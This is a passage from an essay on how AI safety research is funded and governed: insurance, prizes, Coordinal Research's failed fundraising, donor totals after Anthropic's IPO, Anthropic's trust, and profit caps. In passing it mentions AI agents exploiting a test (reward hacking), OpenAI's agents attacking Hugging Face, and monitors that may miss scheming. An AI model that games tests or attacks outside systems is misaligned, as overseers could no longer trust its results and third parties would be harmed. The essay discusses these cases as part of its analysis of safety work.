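However, a company that buys something because the law requires it usually wants the cheapest product that passes the inspection. Investors will then fund work on whatever the inspectors check. If the official test measures how often a monitor catches accidental leaks, the law will create a market for such monitors and may do nothing about scheming.

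Insurers could be more demanding customers, since they lose money if the safeguards fail. An insurer might charge a developer less for using a good monitor, or refuse to cover a developer without one. But insurance can also make people careless. In Arrow's example of fire insurance, no insurer will cover a warehouse for more than its contents are worth, because the owner would then have a reason to burn it down. Even an ordinary policy makes the owner a little less careful about fires. The usual remedy is to make policyholders bear part of each loss.

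This could work for accidents that cost millions of dollars and happen often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. It would help much less with a catastrophe, because an insurer can't pay out more than it has. Beyond that point, the insurer's shareholders, like the developer's, have no financial reason to care about further damage.

### Prizes and promises to buy

Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, describe two tools that governments can use when markets fund research badly. They can subsidise the research, or they can strengthen property rights so that companies keep more of its value. Stronger property rights would have an obvious drawback in AI safety, because they can limit who uses a good method, and it is usually best if every developer uses it. A subsidy avoids this problem. In the example, investors would pay $2.7 million for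 the project as it stands, so a subsidy of about $17.3 million would be enough to start it.

A funder pays a prize only if the project succeeds. To satisfy the investors, the funder would have to promise the missing $321 million. It would have a 20% chance of paying that in five years, so at a 3% discount rate the promise has an expected cost of about $55 million today. A grant for the whole project would cost only $20 million. The prize costs more because investors want a 30% annual return for taking the risk.

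A prize may still be the better choice if the funder can't tell good projects from bad ones. Suppose only one in four promising proposals has a 20% chance of success, and the others have none. The funder would need to make four grants, for $80 million in total, to be reasonably confident of supporting a viable project. If the founders and their investors know which project is viable, only that one will compete for the prize, and the expected cost remains $55 million. The prize loses this advantage if they don't know either.

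Someone also has to decide whether a project has succeeded. That would be easy if a prize rewarded closing most of the gap on a well-designed sycophancy test, although contestants might exploit the test as Anthropic's agents did. It would be almost impossible for a prize for solving alignment, because the judges would have as much trouble as everyone else telling whether a solution was right.

In an advance purchase commitment, the funder promises to buy a certain amount of a product if someone makes it. Governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production. Unlike a simple prize, such a promise can depend on whether people want the product. In AI safety, a group of donors might promise to pay for the first thousand organisations that choose to use a new monitor, provided it passes tests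 that its makers haven't seen. This kind of commitment would suit tools much better than theory, because a theoretical result, such as a proof that a method fails, isn't something organisations would install.

Governments have some experience with contests of this kind. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch described how the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War. It announced roughly what it wanted, and companies built one to three prototypes at their own expense. The Air Corps flew them all, then gave the winner a production contract and the losers nothing.

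By the early 1960s, a new aircraft or missile cost between $500 million and $2 billion to develop, and no company could afford to lose that much. The Air Force therefore chose between drawings and paid the winner's costs. Companies had a strong incentive to be optimistic about their designs, and the Air Force tended to choose the most optimistic proposals. Hitch thought this was seriously inefficient, though he had no complete solution.

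Many of today's safety projects resemble the pre-war aircraft. A team can build and test a monitor for a few million dollars, so it could enter a contest and survive if it lost. Hobbhahn's projects with $100 million of computing are closer to the missiles. For these, payments that grow as the results improve, like those he proposed, seem more practical than a single prize at the end.

### Shorter waits and patient investors

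Budish and colleagues analyse another remedy, letting companies show sooner that a drug works. A trial can use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign such as a change in a tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. In the invented example, cutting the wait from five years to two reduces the share the company must capture from 37% to 17%.

Safety tests can do the same for AI. If developers and regulators accept a good result on a test, a company can start selling without waiting for a dangerous model to appear. The test also helps customers tell good products from bad ones. So a donor who pays for a test may also attract investment to the problem. But a model can pass a safety test without being safe, just as a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer. A poor test will attract investors to products that don't work.

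Founders could also share their risks. A venture fund can invest in 30 companies and do well if two succeed, but a founder usually has only one company. Several safety start-ups might therefore put some of their shares into a common trust, so that founders who fail still receive something from those who succeed. This would make it easier to attempt difficult projects. The trust can't hold too large a portion of the shares, though, for the reason Arrow gave about insurance. The more founders receive from other people's companies, the less they lose if their own fails.

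Some investors might accept a lower return because they care about safety, and they could fund companies that others would reject. An investor who wants a 30% annual return would turn down a company that captures 15% of its project's value, but one who wants 5% would be satisfied if the company captured only about 13%.

They can't do as much for the team that captures 5%. Its expected revenue is only $10 million, and the project costs $20 million, so even investors who just want their money back would lose half of it on average. A foundation might still find this attractive. It would support $20 million of research for an expected cost of about $10 million, which it would have to regard as a donation.

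## Whether philanthropy can pay instead

If investors won't pay for such research, donors could cover the whole cost. Some founders who might have preferred donations started companies because they did not expect donors to give enough money in time. One of them was Jacques Thibodeau, who argued in 2025 for automating alignment research outside the AI companies. His organisation, Coordinal Research, tried both the for-profit and non-profit routes, raised little money from either, and stopped work in 2026.

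### An automated laboratory for safety researchers

Ronak Mehta, who has a doctorate in machine learning, left an engineering job in late 2024, soon after finishing MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He joined Catalyze Impact, a programme for people starting AI safety organisations, and by early 2025 he was working with Thibodeau.

They wanted to build a platform that would run safety experiments on request. A researcher would type an instruction, such as a request to repeat a paper's experiment with one change. The system would set up an isolated computer, gather background information, write the code, run the experiment and return a report, along with a record of its steps for people to check. Another tool would help researchers turn a rough idea into a detailed plan.

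Coordinal Research estimated in its pitch on Manifund that a reasonably sized research target would cost about $100, not counting graphics processors. The founders had collected more than 400 open questions in AI safety to try. They planned to publish the findings but keep the system private and let only vetted alignment researchers use it, since it could also speed up capabilities research.

They spent most of the first half of 2025 on grant applications and demonstrations. They prepared pitches for Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), the British research agency ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute, but won no grants. Their pitch on Manifund raised an initial $10,000.

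The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, turned them down because of their legal form. They had applied as a company, then told the fund two weeks before its decision that they were becoming a non-profit. The fund replied that it could not support for-profits and that the change was too large to consider in the same round, according to Thibodeau, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as jacquesthibs. It added that it was generally good when people ran for-profits, and that other grantmakers could fund them. Thibodeau had found no mention online of the rule against funding for-profits.

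In April 2025 a funder who had turned both founders down got back in touch. Mehta spent about three hours writing him a single email, which led to a $125,000 investment on a SAFE with a "most favoured nation" clause, which entitles the investor to the best terms the company later offers on another SAFE. The founders still could not decide which form to choose. Eventually Mehta got tired of the question and spent a day registering a company. He was frustrated by how long grantmakers took to reply, and the founders worried that they could not expand later without investors' money.

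Mehta says more than half of a sum like the $125,000 investment goes on computing and contractors. That leaves two people with less than $62,500 for six months, or less than about $5,200 a month each. At the median OpenAI researcher's rate of $2,400 a day, the whole investment would have paid for one person's agents for 52 working days.

In September 2025 the founders joined a start-up programme and began work on a product for overseeing AI agents. Mehta says that he and the other AI safety founders there learned that they would have to give up many of their safety aims to attract strong funding. He and Thibodeau parted in October. Mehta found another co-founder in November, but they parted in January.

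### A better score and a rejected budget

Mehta then made a last attempt to show that his system worked. He tested it on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Each task comes with a working but mediocre solution. The agent tries to improve it, and its score is

(agent's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result),

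where the reference result comes from a good solution by a human expert. An agent that improves nothing scores 0, and one that matches the expert scores 1. Suppose the starting program makes 40 errors and the expert's makes 20. An agent whose program makes only 10 errors has improved it by 30 where the expert improved it by 20, so it scores 1.5.

Over a month, Mehta spent about $30,000 on computing and raised his average score from 0.547 to 1.624, excluding some outliers. He ran the full set about 17 times and single tasks another 77 times. By the end, six of the seven tasks reliably gave real results without cheating, and three scored well above the expert's solution. The average alone doesn't show how evenly scores were spread across tasks, since an agent that scored 1 on six tasks and 5.4 on the seventh would also average about 1.6.

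Mehta used the same model throughout, Claude Sonnet 4, so the improvement came from his software. Thibodeau had predicted that good software would let outsiders get more from weaker models. But the developers of newer models soon reported scores that matched or beat his, so the advantage did not last. The tasks are also ordinary machine-learning engineering, so a high score on them is no evidence that the system could choose a good safety question or interpret the answer.

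The platform did worse. When Mehta asked a friend to try it, the friend could not work out how to use it.

Meanwhile, Mehta had been talking to Coefficient since December. Coefficient was interested in a group that would use AI to replicate published research, and he sent it a one-year budget of $1 million. It would have paid for three engineers or researchers, roughly two full-time contractors, a part-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing. Coefficient declined in April 2026, saying he did not have enough research experience. By then he was burned out and had decided to stop unless somebody funded the work. The company still exists on paper, and the investor is keeping the SAFE in case Mehta revives the company.

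### Two founders' explanations

Mehta mainly concludes that outside groups struggle to build safety tools that others would not have built anyway. Claude Code made some of his early agent software redundant, and it now has a feature much like his tool for managing several agents at once. Other developers have since released oversight tools like his. Luthien had the same trouble with its controls for coding agents.

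Mehta thinks each legal form pushes founders towards a different kind of low-risk project. Most of the for-profit safety work that can attract funding is security middleware, software that sits between a customer's AI and its other systems and checks what passes through. Non-profits have "effectively one big funder", which prefers people with research credentials and projects whose value is already widely accepted. He believes the most useful work often fits neither description.

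He also thinks a grant that is too small may do harm, because the founder keeps trying for months without being able to do the work properly and has to raise money the whole time. Mehta says he would have needed six to twelve months without thinking about fundraising.

Thibodeau says he and Mehta went for-profit because they expected donors to give too little, especially if powerful AI arrived soon. He later found it "incredibly hard" to work on the difficult parts of the problem inside a company, and he is again considering a non-profit, though that has its own difficulties. Investors' money gave Coordinal a little more time, but it also gave the company a reason to build something other than the laboratory it had planned.

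### What can one failure show?

A small team can lose a lot of time moving between non-profit and for-profit forms, as Coordinal did. Its founders missed at least one funding round because of the Long-Term Future Fund's rule. Starting a company did not solve the problem of slow donors, because the company did not raise enough money to finish the work. Most of what it raised came from one person who already knew the founders' ideas.

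Coefficient's rejection of Coordinal does not show that donors refused to fund automated safety research. It came a couple of months before the launch of Resolution, which got $160 million for a plan that relies heavily on automation. Even in 2025, other non-profits raised large sums. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, which had 15 researchers, won commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. FAR.AI had been publishing research since 2022, while Coordinal had an unfinished product.

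Mehta also blames himself for much of it. He was doing three jobs, rarely showed anyone his work, and refused to give funders the numbers they wanted on how much his project might reduce the danger from AI. He thinks he should have spent the money on RE-Bench six to ten months earlier. With better results in mid-2025, he might have persuaded a funder, or newer models might have overtaken him anyway; we can't tell which from one company's history.

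### How much donors now give

The supply of donations has changed a lot since Coordinal's founders made their decision. The table shows what four large funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and roughly what they may give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
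| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Total | $490 million | $1.7 billion |

These are rough estimates. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is double the $177 million it added to its published total in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to give away about $1 billion across all its causes. Its share for AI safety is a guess, and would also cover biosecurity, computer security and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, has said it plans to donate $100 million.

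Coefficient Giving's own figures are the firmest evidence. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The budget Mehta submitted was about a thousandth of Coefficient's spending for the year, so Coefficient could easily have afforded it.

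Coefficient now approves grants faster, too. A typical grant needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The money is for an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

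The belief that donors are too slow and too poor is no longer true for well-known researchers, but an engineer without a research record still has good reason to hold it.

### The $370 billion projection

Much more money may follow. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) argued in May that AI companies were about to create hundreds of billions of dollars in new charitable funds. She valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that its employees donate.

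The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that her total came to roughly $370 billion. If the owners give away 10% of that each year, charities will receive about $37 billion a year. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that this was comparable to four or five Gates Foundations, and that it is less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

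Most of the money will probably go to other causes, including global health. The table shows how much AI safety would receive each year at different rates of giving, using invented shares of 2%, 5% and 10%.

| Given away each year | 2% to AI safety | 5% to AI safety | 10% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of $370 billion | $150 million | $370 million | $740 million |
| 5% | $370 million | $930 million | $1.9 billion |
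| 10% | $740 million | $1.9 billion | $3.7 billion |

The lowest figure is less than Longview alone may give in 2026, and the highest is more than twice the four funders' expected total. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the assets at about $400 billion and calls a 10% rate reasonable, but warns that outcomes could vary far more than a single estimate suggests.

### Have the share sales happened?

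When Smith spoke to Berger, both companies were still planning to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They were offered at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it has promised but not yet issued.

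After a listing, donors may still have to wait before they can sell their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out when each group's money might become available. The table shows the paper's values, all adjusted to the offer price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When it could reach charities | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | Anthropic has put the shares into a fund that it owns |
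| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Employees have pledged the shares |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Not legally binding |

Ransohoff's projection left about $150 billion to come from Anthropic's founders and employees. At the offer price, their pledges and the match come to $178 billion on paper, already more than she expected. But the founders' pledges, which are the largest part, are also the least certain, because Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

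Employees can sell shares a little sooner. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* says many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, they may put the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives an immediate tax deduction but lets them choose the charity later. The law sets no deadline for paying out the money.

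The delay matters if Irving is right that superintelligence could arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2029. If an employee donated shares in May 2027 and took a year to choose a charity, the charity would get the money in May 2028, around the start of that period. Coefficient also favours spending more now. It thinks money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they take time to hire and plan.

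Anthropic's early gifts have not favoured safety research either. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million to place early-career workers in non-profits and $50 million for Bay Area charities. Anthropic also gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That gift may help safety, but it does not pay for experiments. The fund and the founders have not yet said whom they will support, so these gifts are weak evidence of where the rest of the money will go.

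### Too few people to choose

Philanthropy needs people to decide which projects deserve the money. In late 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team had three people investigating grants, and it gave more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator. Julian Hazell of Coefficient has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

If each grantmaker handles $47 million a year, giving away an extra $1.9 billion a year would take about 40 more grantmakers. That is not many people, but they need to understand the research well enough to turn down a bad proposal, and anyone who can do that could usually do the research themselves. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint.

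More staff seem to help. Hazell said that when the team tripled, its grants grew from $40 million to over $140 million a year, and the good done per dollar stayed about the same. This is a funder's judgement of its own choices, and nobody can yet measure how much those grants reduced the danger. Still, his account suggests Coefficient was missing good projects when it had fewer people.

Grantmakers have so little time per proposal that they rely on an applicant's past work. Carlsmith likewise suggested asking who produced a piece of research. This suits theory, where nobody can predict which idea will succeed, but it works less well for a platform like Coordinal's, which a funder can test by giving it to a few researchers and seeing whether they keep using it. Mehta's platform was not ready by that test either, but he would have learned this sooner and with less effort than from a long grant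 application.

Founders can also apply to smaller funders. Manifund lets individual grantmakers make their own decisions and can send money within days. BlueDot began making quick grants to new projects in 2026 and may give about $4 million that year. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give $20 million in its first year, planned to answer its first applicants in about two months and to hold four rounds a year. None of them could pay for a large computing budget, but if they had all existed in mid-2025, they could have covered Coordinal's $30,000 experiment.

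Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has started Project Tailwind to find and fund founders, and thinks many of the best candidates work at frontier AI companies. Mehta, who already had a project, now advises caution about starting organisations.

### One funder's opinions

In early 2025, many AI safety organisations got about 80% of their budgets from Coefficient. It supplied 82% of the four funders' total that year. Its share may fall to 59% in 2026, but a project it rejects still has few other places to ask for a large sum.

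A funder this large can leave a gap even when its choices are reasonable. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, stopped supporting several kinds of work, including that of organisations tied to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Resolution has since taken on some of that institute's theoretical research, so Coefficient's money now reaches that research through Resolution. Coefficient wants more independent donors. It has estimated that the projects it recommends to them do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants, because they include work that Good Ventures is badly placed to support.

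New donors from AI companies could give projects a wider choice of funders, though not if the donors all think alike. Some people in the field expect Anthropic's employees to prefer funding technical research over campaigns to stop or slow AI. That preference might suit founders of automated safety projects, but it would suit a group less if its automated research concluded that alignment would not work in time.

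### Living off the companies' shares

Donors with AI shares also create a financial problem. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company brought in researchers from METR and Redwood to investigate. Redwood could send its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, partly because Coefficient had given it a $36 million grant the previous November. Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from Facebook shares, but much of the next wave of funding will come from shares in the companies that groups like Redwood investigate.

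The Next Web points out that if AI companies lose value, the money for checking them will shrink when people may need it most. In Anthropic's first days of trading, its shares fell from about $95 to $87.64 by 23 November. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that the company's fund, its employees' pledges and its match were worth $156 billion at the higher price. At the lower price, the same holdings were worth $144 billion. The difference is about seven times what the four funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

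Few charities would notice a fall like that, because donors would still have far more than they could give away quickly. A fall of 80% or 90% would be much more serious, especially for groups that had hired staff expecting the money. Funders can reduce this risk by selling shares early and paying for several years at once. Coefficient's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years.

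Selling early also weakens the conflict of interest, because a donor who has sold her shares loses nothing if their price falls. Suppose a charity proves that a leading alignment method fails, and the proof lowers the share price of a company that relies on the method. A donor who still holds the shares loses money because of research she paid for. She may be glad to know the truth anyway, but the charity's director will be aware of the risk of displeasing her before the next grant application.

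Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic. KSL reports that they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Their charitable money may still grow with Anthropic's success. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that he didn't want AI companies regulating themselves.

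The OpenAI Foundation is much closer to the company its wealth comes from. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities have questioned its independence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba heads the foundation's AI resilience programme. He knows the technology very well, but a researcher who suspects that OpenAI's models are dangerous might prefer to seek funding elsewhere.

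### Public money

Governments can fund safety research without owning AI shares, though the British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project also takes money from OpenAI. The project's fund totals roughly $36 million, less than a quarter of Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

Mehta's $1 million budget (about £750,000) would have been within the fund's usual limit of £1 million, although his work would have had to fit its research topics. A grant of that size could pay for many experiments like Anthropic's in April, but not for computing on the scale Hobbhahn imagines.

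Berger told Smith that the British and American safety institutes have also found it hard to keep staff, and Irving left the British one to found Resolution. Berger thinks philanthropy should pay for public goods like this until governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the experts trained with philanthropic money. To hire them, regulators would have to compete with salaries like Resolution's.

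## Whether a company can be held to its safety purpose

Donors can stop funding an organisation that changes its aims. A company with enough customers no longer needs donors, so anyone who wants it to keep working on safety has to trust its founders or rely on an enforceable rule. Most such rules work only if people inside the company choose to enforce them.

### Getting pulled sideways

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move from its stated purpose towards whatever its funders or customers reward. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn, whose own company could drift, gives the example of a company that starts by selling safety evaluations to AI developers. The developers also want capability tests and training environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. The company could drift towards these products because they pay better than safety evaluations and the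 same engineers can build them.

His other examples also start innocently. A monitor that watches agents for bad behaviour can also show where they are slow or incompetent, and customers may pay more for that information. A company might also find that there are too few AI developers to sustain it, and start serving ordinary businesses whose problems may have little to do with more dangerous systems.

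A company can drift from its safety purpose even if its founders still care about safety. Suppose it has ten engineers working on safety evaluations, and each year it hires ten more to build training environments because most orders are for those. After three years, the ten people on safety are a quarter of the staff. Investors who bought shares because of the environments, and engineers who joined to build them, will resist any attempt to shift back to safety.

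Hobbhahn also worries about motivated reasoning, including his own. For almost every decision that trades safety for profit, somebody can argue that the decision will help safety in the long run. Selling training environments might help the company grow and so increase its safety budget. Building monitors for everyday failures might teach its engineers to build better monitors of every kind. He thinks both arguments can be true, but that it is very hard to tell when they are.

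For example, a hypothetical company with ten safety researchers could hire 30 engineers to build training environments and use the profits to pay for five more researchers. It would then do 50% more safety work. But because it hired six engineers for every extra researcher, the world would be better off only if each engineer did, on average, less than a sixth as much harm as an extra researcher did good. Nobody knows how to measure that ratio, and founders who would profit from hiring the engineers have an incentive to underestimate it.

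### Mechanize and Thibodeau's question

In April 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, to found Mechanize, which builds training environments and aims eventually to automate all work. Critics in AI safety were angry because donors had funded Epoch's research to help the world prepare for powerful AI, and its former staff were now using their expertise to make it arrive sooner. Mechanize didn't claim to be a safety company, so it had no safety mission to drift from. But a charity's legal purpose binds only the charity, so its staff can leave and use what they know elsewhere.

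Thibodeau, who was then choosing a legal form for Coordinal, responded with *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* He complained that founders got contradictory advice, sometimes from the same person a month apart. People told evaluation companies that they were just doing the AI developers' work for them, and told anyone automating research that their work was really capabilities work. Founders could avoid the criticism by not starting a company, or by starting one that ignored the important problems.

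Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Thibodeau posted the question, replied that almost all start-ups are good for the world. He thought the harmful ones were mainly those that try to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. But people in AI safety are unusually likely to start these harmful companies, because they expect powerful AI before most investors do and can make money from being right.

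A more pessimistic reader wrote that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies building general-purpose frontier AI. Someone else counted interpretability, evaluation and security companies as beneficial and called Anthropic a debatable case.

These replies mostly judge a company by its product, which is a sensible start, but that judgment can change over time. The evaluation company in Hobbhahn's example would have passed this test when it opened and might have failed it three years later.

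### The duty to balance interests

Founders who want to hold their company to its safety purpose often begin by choosing a public benefit corporation. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, has offered the form since 2013, as Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo explain in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors to consider the shareholders' interests, the public benefit, and the people the company's conduct materially affects.

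The law doesn't give these interests any particular weights. A director satisfies the duty if her decision is well informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

Suppose the directors of an evaluation company move most of its safety researchers to work on training environments. If somebody sues, the directors can argue that the revenue will pay for more safety work later. Hobbhahn warns founders not to believe this argument too easily, but it would probably be a good legal defence.

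Few people can sue. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a rich critic could buy enough to sue, though she would still have to win under the lenient test.

In a private start-up, the people with the 2% stake needed to sue are mostly the founders, their investors and perhaps a few early employees, all of whom may have wanted the more profitable work. A foundation could buy a 2% stake so that it could sue, which would cost $400,000 if the company were worth $20 million. The people whom the safety work is meant to protect cannot sue as beneficiaries, because the directors owe them no legal duty.

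The Delaware Code also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The report must state the company's objectives, the standards it uses and the facts about its progress, but the board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company doesn't have to make the report public. Founders can write stricter rules into the charter, such as requiring public reports or outside certification.

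Shareholders can also remove the public benefit from the charter. The current statute requires no special vote for this, so the usual rule for charter changes applies. The board must propose the change, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it.

The duty is more useful to directors who want to put safety first. If they turn down a lucrative contract because it would speed up dangerous research, an investor will find it hard to prove they broke the law.

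### Votes and board seats

Directors can refuse a contract or dismiss the chief executive, so whether a company keeps to its purpose depends a lot on who elects them. Founders often keep control through shares with extra votes, as at Luthien. This can protect the purpose from investors, but not if the founders change their minds or leave.

A mission-minded shareholder can also lose a majority without selling anything. If it holds 60 of a company's 100 shares and the company issues 50 more to new investors, its stake falls to 40%. Michael Dorff, a law professor quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, recommends a separate class of shares with the right to elect a majority of the board. New investors then can't outvote the owner of those shares in electing that majority, however many ordinary shares they buy.

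Apollo Research chose a more modest arrangement, reserving "mission seats" on its board for independent directors. There will be two such seats if the board grows from three members to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project.

But the other two directors can outvote the mission director, and two mission directors on a board of six would have only a third of the votes. Apollo's announcement also leaves open who can appoint or dismiss them. A mission director can still see the company's plans, object early, and resign publicly if the others ignore him. Such a resignation could hurt Apollo, which needs the trust of researchers and AI developers.

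Apollo also tried to choose investors who understood its mission. More people wanted to invest than it had room for, so it had some choice, which a founder with only one offer would not have. One of its investors is connected to Macroscopic, which also funds AI safety through donations. Apollo says it is still working on further safeguards. Because the company is less than a year old, it is too early to know whether the existing ones will hold up in a bad year or when it is offered a very tempting contract.

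### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic uses the kind of special share that Dorff recommends. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns the company's Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the shares carry no right to profits and generally no vote on other matters. The trust therefore cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can appoint directors who might dismiss him.

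The seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they jointly direct a single share with 50.1% of the voting power, including in elections for the other three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, so four of them can outvote all the public investors. The prospectus warns that this arrangement could lead to decisions that conflict with those investors' financial interests.

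A safeguard like this depends on the trustees using their power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out in October, shortly before the company went public, that one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Amodei, entitled to break a tie. The trust had the right to choose a majority, but Amodei and the shareholders' directors could then outvote its appointees.

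The trustees choose their own successors, so outsiders cannot replace them if they become too friendly with the company. It may also be possible to overrule them. The trust agreement isn't public, but loops assumed that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The blogger Zvi read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if enough employees voted with them. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

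The prospectus provides for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have left and their special share has ended, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody can replace the whole board at once. If someone else acquires the trust's shares, the directors must still follow the public benefit rules. But those rules require them to balance interests, a duty that is easy to satisfy.

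Day-to-day decisions are less clear. The law scholar Kevin Frazier said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring the company to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Anthropic had also promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

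A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous systems built by less careful people. But a company is also most tempted to continue without adequate safeguards during a close race, so the pledge no longer applies when it would have mattered most. The trust's power to choose directors did not prevent the change, and people outside the company had no obvious way to enforce a policy that Anthropic had written for itself.

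A small safety company doesn't face quite the same pressure, because it isn't racing to train the most powerful model. Its equivalent pledge might be never to sell training environments. If the pledge appears only on its website, the founders can delete it when a customer places a large order. They could instead put it in a contract with a foundation that funds them, which could demand its money back if they break it. They could also issue special shares like Anthropic's, though investors may accept unusual terms from a famous company that they would refuse from an unknown one.

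### Profit caps and gambling

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. It first tried to restrain profit by capping investors' returns, with anything above the caps going to the non-profit. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* says that Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and that OpenAI capped Microsoft's share of future profits at 100 times that amount.

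In the discussion of Thibodeau's question, one reader suggested a much lower limit. A start-up could sell someone an option to buy it for $1 billion. If it became worth $5 billion, the option holder could buy it for $1 billion and keep the difference, so the original owners would have no reason to make it worth more than $1 billion. When another reader replied that OpenAI had already tried a cap, the first said OpenAI's cap had the opposite effect, because investors who can make up to 100 times their money will want strategies that return much more than that if they work.

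Suppose investors put $10 million into a company with two possible plans. The steady plan is certain to return them $50 million. The gamble has a 10% chance of returning $5 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The table shows the investors' expected return from each plan under different caps.

| Cap on investors' return | Steady plan | Gamble | Investors prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $500 million | The gamble |
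| 100 times | $50 million | $100 million | The gamble |
| 50 times | $50 million | $50 million | Neither |
| 20 times | $50 million | $20 million | The steady plan |
| 3 times | $30 million | $3 million | The steady plan |

A 100-fold cap rewards gambling much more than a low cap would, but less than having no cap does. The reader's claim is therefore right only when the alternative is a lower cap. A high cap could also become a target if it leads investors to expect returns that high. The calculation leaves out this effect.

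However, the option gives its holder a strong reason to encourage gambles, because the holder gains only if the company becomes worth more than $1 billion. The start-up would therefore have to sell the option to someone with no influence over its plans.

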